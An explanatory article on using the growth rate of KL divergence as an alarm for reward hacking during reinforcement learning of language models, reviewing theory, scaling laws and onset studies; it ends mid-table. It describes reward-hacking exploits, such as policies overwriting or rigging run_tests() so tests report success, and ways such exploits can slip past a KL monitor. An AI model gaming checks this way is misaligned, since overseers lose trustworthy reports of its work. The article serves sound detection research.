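# The growth rate of KL divergence as an online alarm for reward hacking

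## What the alarm measures and why it might work

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, receives a score for each one, and shifts its probabilities towards the responses that scored well. During this stage, engineers usually log how far the model has moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Some practitioners treat a sudden acceleration in KL divergence as an alarm, because they think it marks the moment when the model stops getting better at its task and starts to exploit the way the task is scored. The alarm is appealing because most runs already log KL divergence at every training step, and measuring it doesn't require a human judge.

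### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The model being trained is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which may come from a reward model (a second network that imitates human preferences) or from a program, such as a set of unit tests. The true reward is the quality this score is meant to represent. Training uses a proxy because nobody can compute the true reward in full.

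Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it. For example, suppose a program earns one point in a coding task if it passes the tests. It is meant to do so by solving the problem, but it can also earn the point by overwriting the function that runs the tests with one that always reports success. Once a few sampled responses do this, training makes such responses more probable, and the proxy reward climbs towards its maximum while the share of solved problems stalls or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

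An alarm is early or late relative to the onset of reward hacking, the training step at which hacking counts as having begun under a stated threshold. In the coding example, the threshold could be 5% of sampled programs overwriting the tests, or 50%, which would put the onset later.

The reward curve alone is a poor guide to reward hacking, since it rises in both good and hacked runs. According to *Lecture 9*, a set of slides on over-optimisation, optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and later worsens it, so a hacked run may well have been healthy for its first half. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports the same problem with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The policy tended to cheat the reward model through particular patterns that earned abnormally high scores, and neither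 the reward nor the training loss showed whether optimisation was going right. The paper compared good and bad policies and found that perplexity, average response length, and the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model were more informative.

### KL divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is the model from which the policy's distance is measured. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that it is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, whereas the training loop keeps refreshing another copy, the old policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

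*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a policy close to the reference model stays near the region where the reward model was trained and where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable. Further from the reference model, a high score is weaker evidence of a good response. Many training set-ups therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, so a larger β penalises distance more heavily.

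At a single position in a response, where the model must choose its next token (a word or a piece of one), the divergence is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary holds only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.5 each. Then

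KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

If the reference had given "no" a probability of only 0.01, the same 50/50 policy would have a KL divergence of 1.614 nats. Lambert explains that this direction of the divergence (the "reverse KL") carries a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference assigned little. This makes KL interesting as a hacking monitor, because an exploit that the starting model almost never produced fits that description. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.368 nats instead of 0.511, so KL is not strictly a distance, although people in the field routinely call it one.

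Responses have more than one token, and the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of its token terms:

KL(response) = Σ over positions t of E[ KL at position t ],

with the expectation taken over beginnings that the policy itself would write. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) relies on the same identity in a study of models that had gone through reinforcement learning. The proof is short. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies splits into one term per token. Averaging each term over the policy's own responses gives the KL at that position, weighted by how often the policy arrives there by each route.

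For example, suppose a response has two tokens. The first contributes the 0.511 nats calculated above. If the first token is "yes", suppose the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to the second, which then contributes nothing. If the first token is "no", suppose the policy follows it with "yes" 80% of the time and the reference does so 50% of the time, a divergence of 0.193 nats. The policy starts with "no" half the time, so the second token adds 0.096 nats on average, bringing the total for the response to 0.607 nats.

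A log may show 0.607 or half of that, depending on whether the software sums the per-token KL or averages it. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of a popular training tool, describes a penalty that sums the per-token KL over the response. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) averages it over the response length instead. The difference matters for long responses. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 400 tokens comes to 4 nats per response. If the model then begins to write 800 tokens at the same average, the sum doubles to 8 nats while the average stays the same, so the summed curve shows a large rise caused entirely by the change in length.

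### Level, growth rate, acceleration and update KL

Four different quantities can hide behind a remark that "KL jumped". Write π_t for the policy after training step t.

- The KL level is KL(π_t || π_ref), the divergence of the current policy from the reference.
- The KL growth rate is the change in the level from one training step to the next.
- The KL acceleration is the change in the growth rate from one training step to the next.
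- The update KL is the divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. The reference plays no part in it.

Some invented numbers make the difference between the level and its rates of change concrete:

| Training step | KL level (nats) | KL growth rate | KL acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | | |
| 101 | 2.1 | 0.1 | |
| 102 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 103 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
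| 104 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

At step 103 the KL divergence is unremarkable, but it is growing three times as fast as it was one step earlier. An alarm on acceleration would go off at that step, while an alarm on the level would go off only once the divergence crossed a fixed threshold chosen by the engineer.

The KL level alone makes a bad alarm, because any policy that learns has to move away from its reference. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of looped language models (which reuse the same layers several times for each token), treats a rising KL, together with a non-negligible gradient, as the sign that training is working at all. In its successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the level grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on the harder MATH problems, it reached only 0.003, and the policy stayed close to where it began. Four further runs with a smaller learning rate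 were near 0.0002 after as many as 421 steps, and their policies never moved meaningfully away from the reference.

The update KL and the growth rate both describe one step of training, but they can differ greatly. Suppose the reference gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each, and a single, unrealistically large update takes the policy from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.368 nats both before and after the update, so the growth rate is zero, but the update KL is 1.758 nats. Unlike the update KL, the growth rate can also be negative, which happens when the policy moves back towards the reference. Hugging Face logs the two divergences as separate metrics, "objective/kl" for the policy against the reference and "policy/approxkl_avg" for consecutive policies, and warns that they are not the same.

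The phrase "per-step KL" is ambiguous. It may mean the level logged at each training step, the growth per step, or the update KL. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), for example, uses "one-step KL budget" for a limit on the update KL. The step may not even be a training step. In *Latent Memory Palace* (2026), the "per-step" terms are the contributions of single tokens to the KL of a sequence. "Spike" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) defines a spike rate as the fraction of training iterations in which the update KL exceeds 0.04, and PPO exceeded that threshold in 73% to 84% of iterations on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. These figures reflect the size of PPO's updates rather than distance from a reference model, so they are not evidence on whether KL spikes accompany reward hacking.

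### Two published positions

Verma (2026) supports the alarm in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's guide to failed runs based on the author's own training on one or a few GPUs. Its chapter on dashboards recommends five signals: the entropy of the policy (how widely it spreads its probability), the reward and its spread, the KL to the reference, the size of the gradient, and the rate of outputs that a program cannot parse. Verma writes that a sudden spike in the KL is "often the signature of reward hacking" or of instability. According to Verma, most failed runs can be seen in these signals 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks.

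Only the dashboard chapter ties hacking to a spike in the KL. Two entries in the catalogue of failures later in the book tie it to a growing KL, but a slow, steady climb would fit them as well as a sudden one. In what Verma calls repetition hacking, the reward holds steady or climbs, the KL rises, and the text decays into loops while the score from an independent judge falls. In "reference drift", the reward climbs and the KL grows without bound while quality on a held-out test declines.

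Others say much the same in passing. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, accepts a slow increase and treats a sudden spike as a problem. *KL divergence explosion*, a help page for monitoring software, calls a runaway KL "usually the prelude to reward hacking". The advice about KL levels is harder to reconcile. Roitman gives 3 to 10 nats as a healthy range, while Verma suggests a maximum of around 0.5 as a starting point. The units may partly explain the difference, since 0.5 nats per token would be 200 nats over a 400-token response. A rule about growth rate at least lets an engineer compare a run with its own recent past, in whatever unit the log uses.

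*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues the opposite, that the reward and KL curves together give no signal of the decline in quality. It counts reward hacking among the failures during which every deployed measurement looks normal. The reward rises because training optimizes it, and the KL stays within its configured bound. Bajaj relies on experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which quality fell beyond a certain KL while the proxy reward kept rising. Detecting the decline requires a separate evaluation against human preferences, which production teams often leave out or run only on the final checkpoint.

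Bajaj's argument relies on published results, with no new training runs, and concerns the level of KL, not its growth rate. The growth rate can still change sharply while KL stays within its bound. For example, under a bound of 10 nats, a run could go from 2 nats to 5 in twenty steps. Bajaj does not discuss whether such a change would mean anything, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

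*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that KL lumps all deviations from the reference together, and that a policy can exploit something as simple as a sycophantic tone with very little effect on the total. This objection applies to the growth rate too, because an exploit that barely changes the total produces no noticeable acceleration.

### Six premises

Neither Verma nor Bajaj breaks the argument into steps, but it needs separate steps because the argument can fail in several unrelated places. If any of premises 1 to 4 below is false, the alarm may stay silent through a hack. If premise 5 is false, it may go off when there is no hack, and if premise 6 is false, it may go off too late.

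1. Exploiting the reward takes the policy away from the reference. The thought is that the starting model seldom produces the exploit, so that a policy which produces it often must have shifted probability onto responses that the reference found unlikely. How far this holds depends on how rare the exploit was to begin with.

2. The departure is large beside ordinary drift. Everything else that the policy learns, from the right answer format to a new habit of phrasing, goes into the same sum. An exploit that adds half a nat per response would be plain to see in a run that is otherwise still, and invisible in a run that gains as much every few steps from honest learning.

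3. The departure shows as a change of pace. It is not enough for the exploit to add a lot of divergence in total. It has to add it quickly enough, compared with what came before, for the growth rate to rise. A hack that spreads evenly over a thousand steps could satisfy the two premises above and still leave a straight line.

4. The logged number reflects the real divergence. What the log holds is an estimate from sampled tokens, and in many runs the training objective contains a penalty whose purpose is to hold that same quantity down.

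5. Other causes seldom produce such a change. Even the alarm's supporters name rivals here. Roitman lists a learning rate that is too high, mode collapse (the policy narrowing to a few stock responses) and a bad batch of data alongside reward hacking. Verma reports KL spikes in entropy collapse as well, typically between steps 20 and 50. The premise is about frequency. If most accelerations in practice come from a badly set learning rate, the alarm is a useful sign of trouble and a weak sign of hacking.

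6. The change comes early enough to act on. Verma's lead of 30 to 100 steps is a figure for failed runs in general, counted back from the point where the reward curve visibly breaks. In a successful hack the reward curve need not break at all. The lead that matters here runs from the alarm to the point at which the exploit has taken over most of the policy's responses, and it has to leave an engineer time to read some samples and stop the run.

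## How KL divergence grows in ordinary training

An acceleration in KL divergence suggests an exploit only if KL would not have accelerated anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against imperfect reward models and found that KL accelerated in every ordinary run. Without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

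### The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Tracking the true reward during training normally requires many expensive human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.

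They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and also measured the gold reward. The policy began as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs. Even without the penalty, PPO limits the size of each update, so the KL from the starting model grows much more slowly than it otherwise would.

The KL level rose almost without interruption in these runs. Gao and colleagues describe the growth as approximately quadratic, based on the general shape of the plotted curves, and do not report a fitted exponent. The experimental design captures only one source of failure, a proxy that has learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly. It leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

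### Why the growth is roughly quadratic

Let δ be the total change in the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) since the start of the run. When δ is zero, the KL is zero too, and because KL can never be negative, this is its minimum. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, so the term proportional to δ vanishes and the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

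F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter and in each pair of parameters together. It is defined as F = E[ g gᵀ ], where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a response and the average is over responses from the starting policy. Even a large change in the parameters adds very little to the KL if it hardly affects the probability of any response.

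A policy with a single parameter shows that the approximation is accurate for small changes but not for large ones. Suppose the policy answers "yes" or "no", the parameter is the log-odds of "yes", and the starting policy gives each answer probability 0.5. Then F is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a change of 0.2, the formula and the exact KL are both 0.0050 nats. For a change of 0.4, the formula gives 0.0200 and the exact value is 0.0196, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL. For a change of 4, the formula gives 2 nats, but the exact value is 0.60. Even a policy that always answers "yes" has a KL of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the starting policy.

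A KL divergence of 4 nats per response may still count as small in this sense. The formula works well if the 4 nats are spread evenly over 400 tokens, at 0.01 nats per token, but it could be badly off if nearly all of the divergence came from two or three tokens.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in their own runs. They explained this with the same expansion, in which the reward changes in proportion to δ and the KL in proportion to δ². They took the fit as a sign that most of the training stayed within the range where the expansion holds. They also hoped that such regularities might help to "detect unexpected behaviors emerging during RL training", which is close to the idea behind the alarm.

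What the KL curve looks like over time depends on how δ grows. Suppose each update moves the parameters by the same amount v in the same direction. After t steps δ = t·v, so

KL ≈ ½ t² vᵀFv,

which is quadratic in t. Now suppose instead that every update is random and independent of the others, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The updates partly cancel, and the expected KL is ½ t·tr(FΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This random walk gives a straight line. Real training presumably has some of both:

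E[KL] ≈ ½ t² vᵀFv + ½ t·tr(FΣ).

The linear term dominates for about the first tr(FΣ)/vᵀFv steps, after which the quadratic term dominates. The expected acceleration of the KL divergence is vᵀFv at every step, regardless of the noise. In a run with steady drift, the KL divergence is therefore expected to accelerate throughout, even if the policy never discovers anything new.

### A run that accelerates throughout

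If a run's KL divergence at step t is 0.0001 t² nats, it reaches 1 nat at step 100 and 4 nats at step 200. Between those steps, the growth rate doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 nats per step, while the acceleration stays at 0.0002 nats per step².

Every update in this run is the same size. Without noise, each update KL is about 0.0001 nats, yet by step 200 the KL level is growing by 400 times that amount per step. The KL behaves like a squared distance, so each equal step adds more to it as the distance grows. Its square root, usually written d, grows linearly, by 0.01 per step.

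Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the growth rate is more than 50% higher than it was 50 steps earlier. In this run, it would give a false alarm at every step from about 50 to 150 and then stay silent, although nothing about the training changes at step 150. Premise 5 of the argument for the alarm, that causes other than hacking seldom make KL grow faster, is false if any acceleration counts. It can hold only for acceleration beyond what a steady drift produces.

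### Whether policies really move in a steady direction

Two studies from 2026 suggest that weights often change linearly during training, at least in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training in 13 settings, covering three training algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The typical R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) was above 0.7 in every setting. The log-probabilities that the models assigned to a fixed set of texts were about as linear. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, R² centred on about 0.4.

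Their explanation fits the drift-plus-noise formula. Training rewards or penalises every token in a response according to the final answer, so some good tokens are penalised and some bad ones are rewarded. These errors mostly cancel over many updates, leaving the average direction of the successful responses. Wang and colleagues also ruled out some alternative explanations by showing that the paths stayed linear when they raised the learning rate tenfold and when they replaced the AdamW optimiser, which smooths updates over time, with plain gradient descent.

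Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found that a single direction in each block of weights accounted for most of the improvement on mathematics problems. Movement along that direction was nearly linear over 500 training steps, with R² above 0.98 for most blocks. They extrapolated from the first 15% of one run to predict its final model. The predicted model scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the fully trained model.

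*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports contrary evidence. A linear fit to the first 10 checkpoints of a run failed to predict more than half of the parameter updates over the next 5. Predicting future updates is harder than fitting a line to a completed path, which may explain part of the disagreement. A fit could also predict the final score well while getting most of the weights wrong, if those weights matter little to the task.

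All of this is indirect evidence about the KL curve. Straight-line movement implies quadratic growth only while the Fisher approximation holds, and published logs often contain too little data to check the curve's shape. For example, *Closing the Loop* reports the KL only for the first and last 20 steps of its runs, and a straight line fits the rise between those windows as well as a parabola does.

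With plain gradient descent, v is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts the KL at a given step to a quarter. Many runs vary the learning rate on a schedule, which alone changes the shape of the KL curve. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a run whose KL would otherwise grow quadratically, the KL's growth rate peaks about 42% of the way through and then declines. A warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises, makes the KL accelerate more near the start.

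### The true reward can peak without a bend in the curve

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The formula that fitted their reinforcement learning runs was

R = d(α − β ln d), with d = √KL,

where R is the gain in gold reward and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty, for which the field uses the same letter.

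To find the peak, differentiate R with respect to d and set the result to zero. This gives α − β ln d − β = 0, so ln d = α/β − 1. If α = 2β, the peak is at ln d = 1, which means d = 2.72 and a KL of 7.4 nats. The run from the previous example reaches that level at about step 272:

| Training step | KL level (nats) | KL growth rate | KL acceleration | Gold reward gain (multiples of β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
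| 100 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 0.0002 | 2.61 |
| 272 | 7.4 | 0.054 | 0.0002 | 2.72 |
| 350 | 12.3 | 0.070 | 0.0002 | 2.62 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 0.100 | 0.0002 | 1.95 |

The growth rate of KL keeps climbing at the same steady pace through step 272, and the proxy reward keeps rising. An engineer with only these curves could train for hundreds of steps past the best version of the model. Bajaj's objection to the alarm concerned the KL level, but for this kind of decline it applies equally to the growth rate.

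The KL at which gold reward peaks is also very sensitive to the constants. With α = 3β, it moves from 7.4 nats to 54.6. Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across proxies of different sizes, but β was smaller for larger proxies, so gold reward peaks at a higher KL when the proxy is larger. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, although the larger policy's KL grew more slowly.

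Retraining the proxy on fresh data during the run also moves the peak. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of splitting the run into k rounds of equal distance and retraining the proxy each time, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. The reward becomes R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which peaks at k times the original distance. In the example, two rounds would double the distance at the peak and so quadruple the KL divergence there, from 7.4 to 29.6 nats. Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail if the rounds become too short.

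The exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Gao and colleagues chose it by trying several, and it cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements of summaries in place of the gold reward. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Quality again rose and then fell, and when the policy was allowed to move far from the reference, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

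### Gradual overoptimisation and discrete exploits

The decline in these experiments is gradual overoptimisation: the proxy's score becomes a worse guide to quality as the policy moves further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, and the policy's answers get steadily longer. The policy doesn't switch to hacking at any one step, although one could place the onset at the peak of the true reward.

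Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mostly to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses. They also show that random errors would not explain it. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. When the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy.

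A response either contains a discrete exploit, such as a program that overwrites the function running its tests, or it does not. Once some sampled responses contain the exploit and score well, the updates gain a new component and no longer follow the steady direction v. The KL curve may then depart from its quadratic path, depending on how the exploit spreads. An alarm on KL acceleration is therefore more likely to detect these exploits than gradual overoptimisation.

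The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 are weak evidence either way about discrete exploits. They did not think their models could actively manipulate the proxy, and they warned that such behaviour might come with phase changes that break their trends. They also cited Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who had found phase transitions in some reinforcement learning environments.

### The same KL can mean different amounts of optimisation

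Gao and colleagues also optimised against their proxies without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for the KL between the resulting policy and the reference is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, we rank all possible responses by score, with u = 0 for the worst and u = 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n draws, or ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u], and E[ln u] is −1/n. The KL is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

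In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL, not always its exact value. If there are only two possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, the KL cannot exceed 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. This is a reasonable assumption for long responses but a doubtful one for answers of one or two words.

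Gao and colleagues found that it took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also to make it fall again. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised.

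They also point out that KL can mislead within a single method. A policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either reward, which can cause false alarms. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behaviour substantially while barely raising KL, so the alarm can miss exploits.

In the one group of runs with a KL penalty, the KL levelled off when the penalty was high enough. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but made no measurable difference to the gold reward at that KL, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping the run early. A reply on the authors' behalf, under leogao's Alignment Forum post presenting the paper, explained that they based this conclusion on seeing that the curves overlapped. They were less confident in it than in their other results because it was sensitive to the training settings. The levelling off matters more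 for the alarm, because a run with a strong penalty does not follow the quadratic baseline.

### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data behind the proxy but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the largest KL that the policy may reach. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

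σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the bound grows with √K. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), extra KL no longer raises it, and the policy risks overoptimising.

In the most favourable case, p = 1, this ceiling is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. The run in the worked example would reach these levels at about steps 266 and 365, so 500 times as much data would add roughly 100 useful steps.

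Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew with √(ln M) (R² = 0.992), while √M and M fitted less well (0.803 and 0.571). ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M) (0.990), and slightly better when they added noise to the labels for that proxy. The experiments therefore support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact square root.

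They used best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled responses, and left policy training to future work, so their results do not retest how KL grows over training steps. The results do change the advice about KL levels, because a limit that was sensible for one proxy may be too loose for another trained on much less data. More data justifies only a small increase in the limit, since doubling the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

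## What happens to KL as an exploit spreads

A discrete exploit first appears in a few responses and can spread to nearly all of them. Researchers mark the start of hacking at quite different points in that spread.

### How researchers date the onset

In ordinary training nobody observes the true reward, so nobody knows exactly when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by planting a known flaw in the reward. In its environment, CHERRL, a language model judge scores each response against a written list of criteria, and this clean score stands in for the true reward. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a sentence in which the response praises itself, and adds a bonus of 0.5 when it finds one. The policy trains on the sum. Two of the paper's authors scored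 a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others for the same prompt, to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following problems, and HealthBench, a set of health questions. The eight runs paired each of four planted features with each dataset, and the policy hacked the reward in six.

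The onset rule requires two measures to reach their thresholds at the same time: the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, and the prevalence of the planted feature among responses with a near-perfect proxy reward. Three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) make 12 pairs, and each pair gives a candidate onset. The most frequent candidate becomes the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all responses earned it, and 0.12 means 24%.

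| Dataset and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, favoured phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

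The features that spread early were mostly those that already tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning the task worked against it at first. Once hacking began, the feature's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the rigid format. That format was probably harder to produce, since the untrained model managed it in 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

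The last column of the table comes from a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching a training log. It has access to prompts, responses, proxy rewards and grading criteria, but not to the clean scores or KL. It compares early responses with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, and measures how common it is at steps in between to narrow down the onset. Four of its six estimates fell within the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed steps, each missed three of the six runs.

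These are good results for dating an onset after the fact. They are weaker evidence for early warning, because the agent could read responses from long after the onset. The test also included only runs with hacking, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets a much higher threshold, defining onset, t50, as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. It covers 325 runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it, so the policy could write its own version and pass. In the others, the policy could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. A program with a rigged run_tests() counted as a hack even if it also solved the problem, so the policy could reach t50 with less loss of quality than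 the word "hack" suggests.

The onset varied a lot between runs with the same settings. The median t50 of five runs differed by 24% on average from the median of five others. A higher hacking rate before training didn't guarantee an earlier t50. SimHack is a simulator that predicts t50 before a run starts. Fitted on ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median t50 of the larger model under eight new settings with an average error of 11.3%. In one of the eight, the error was exactly zero, possibly because no run reached 50%, in which case the last step counts as the onset. Without that setting, the average error is 12.9%.

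Other definitions use a relative threshold instead of a fixed share. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, count a model as hacking once its exploiting responses outnumber its correct ones, or once its rate of correct responses falls below half the starting model's. On hard problems, where perhaps 10% of responses are correct, a model would count as hacking if 11% were exploits.

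The onset of hacking also depends on whether failed attempts count. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and found that, from the first step, the models tried to rewrite the test function in many responses. These attempts earned no reward, so the models shifted to trying to write correct solutions. A rule that counts attempts would put the onset at step 1, and no KL alarm could come earlier, because the policy and the reference are still practically the same at that point.

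### The two-way exploit model

A simple calculation shows where the KL signal falls relative to these thresholds. It is illustrative only. Suppose a response either uses one particular exploit or doesn't. The reference policy uses it with probability p0 = 0.01, the current policy uses it with probability p, and everything else about the policy stays the same. Then

KL = p ln( p/p0 ) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p0) ).

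"Everything else stays the same" means that the policy has kept the reference's relative probabilities among exploiting responses, and likewise among the rest. In a real run both change, and the full divergence is

KL(total) = KL(two-way) + p · KL(within exploiting responses) + (1 − p) · KL(within the rest).

Neither added term can be negative, so the two-way figure is the smallest KL a policy can have if it uses the exploit with probability p. A policy that always exploits has a KL of at least ln(1/p0) nats from the reference, or 4.61 nats when p0 is 0.01.

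To get a curve over time, the model also needs a rule for how p grows. The simplest rule multiplies the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), by the same factor at every training step. The log-odds z = ln( p/(1 − p) ) then rise at a constant pace r. Let z0 be the log-odds under the reference policy. Differentiating gives

dp/dt = r p(1 − p) and dKL/dp = z − z0,

and the product of the two is the KL growth rate:

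growth rate = r · p(1 − p) · (z − z0).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses exploit. The factor z − z0 measures how far the odds have moved from the reference, and it keeps growing, which pushes the peak of the product past the halfway point. Differentiating again gives

acceleration = r² · p(1 − p) · [ 1 + (1 − 2p)(z − z0) ].

The growth rate peaks where the acceleration is zero, which requires (2p − 1)(z − z0) = 1. At p = 0.60, z − z0 is 5.00 and 0.20 × 5.00 = 1, so the peak is at 60%. The acceleration peaks where

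2(1 − 2p) + (z − z0)[ 1 − 6p(1 − p) ] = 0,

which holds at p = 0.288, or about 29%. Neither peak depends on r.

The timing does depend on r, and CHERRL offers a realistic value. In the HealthBench run with favoured phrases, the prevalence of the phrases reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.098 per step and then by 0.101. With r = 0.1, the model gives these values:

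| Share of responses that exploit (p) | Steps since p was 0.01 | KL level (nats) | KL growth rate | KL acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
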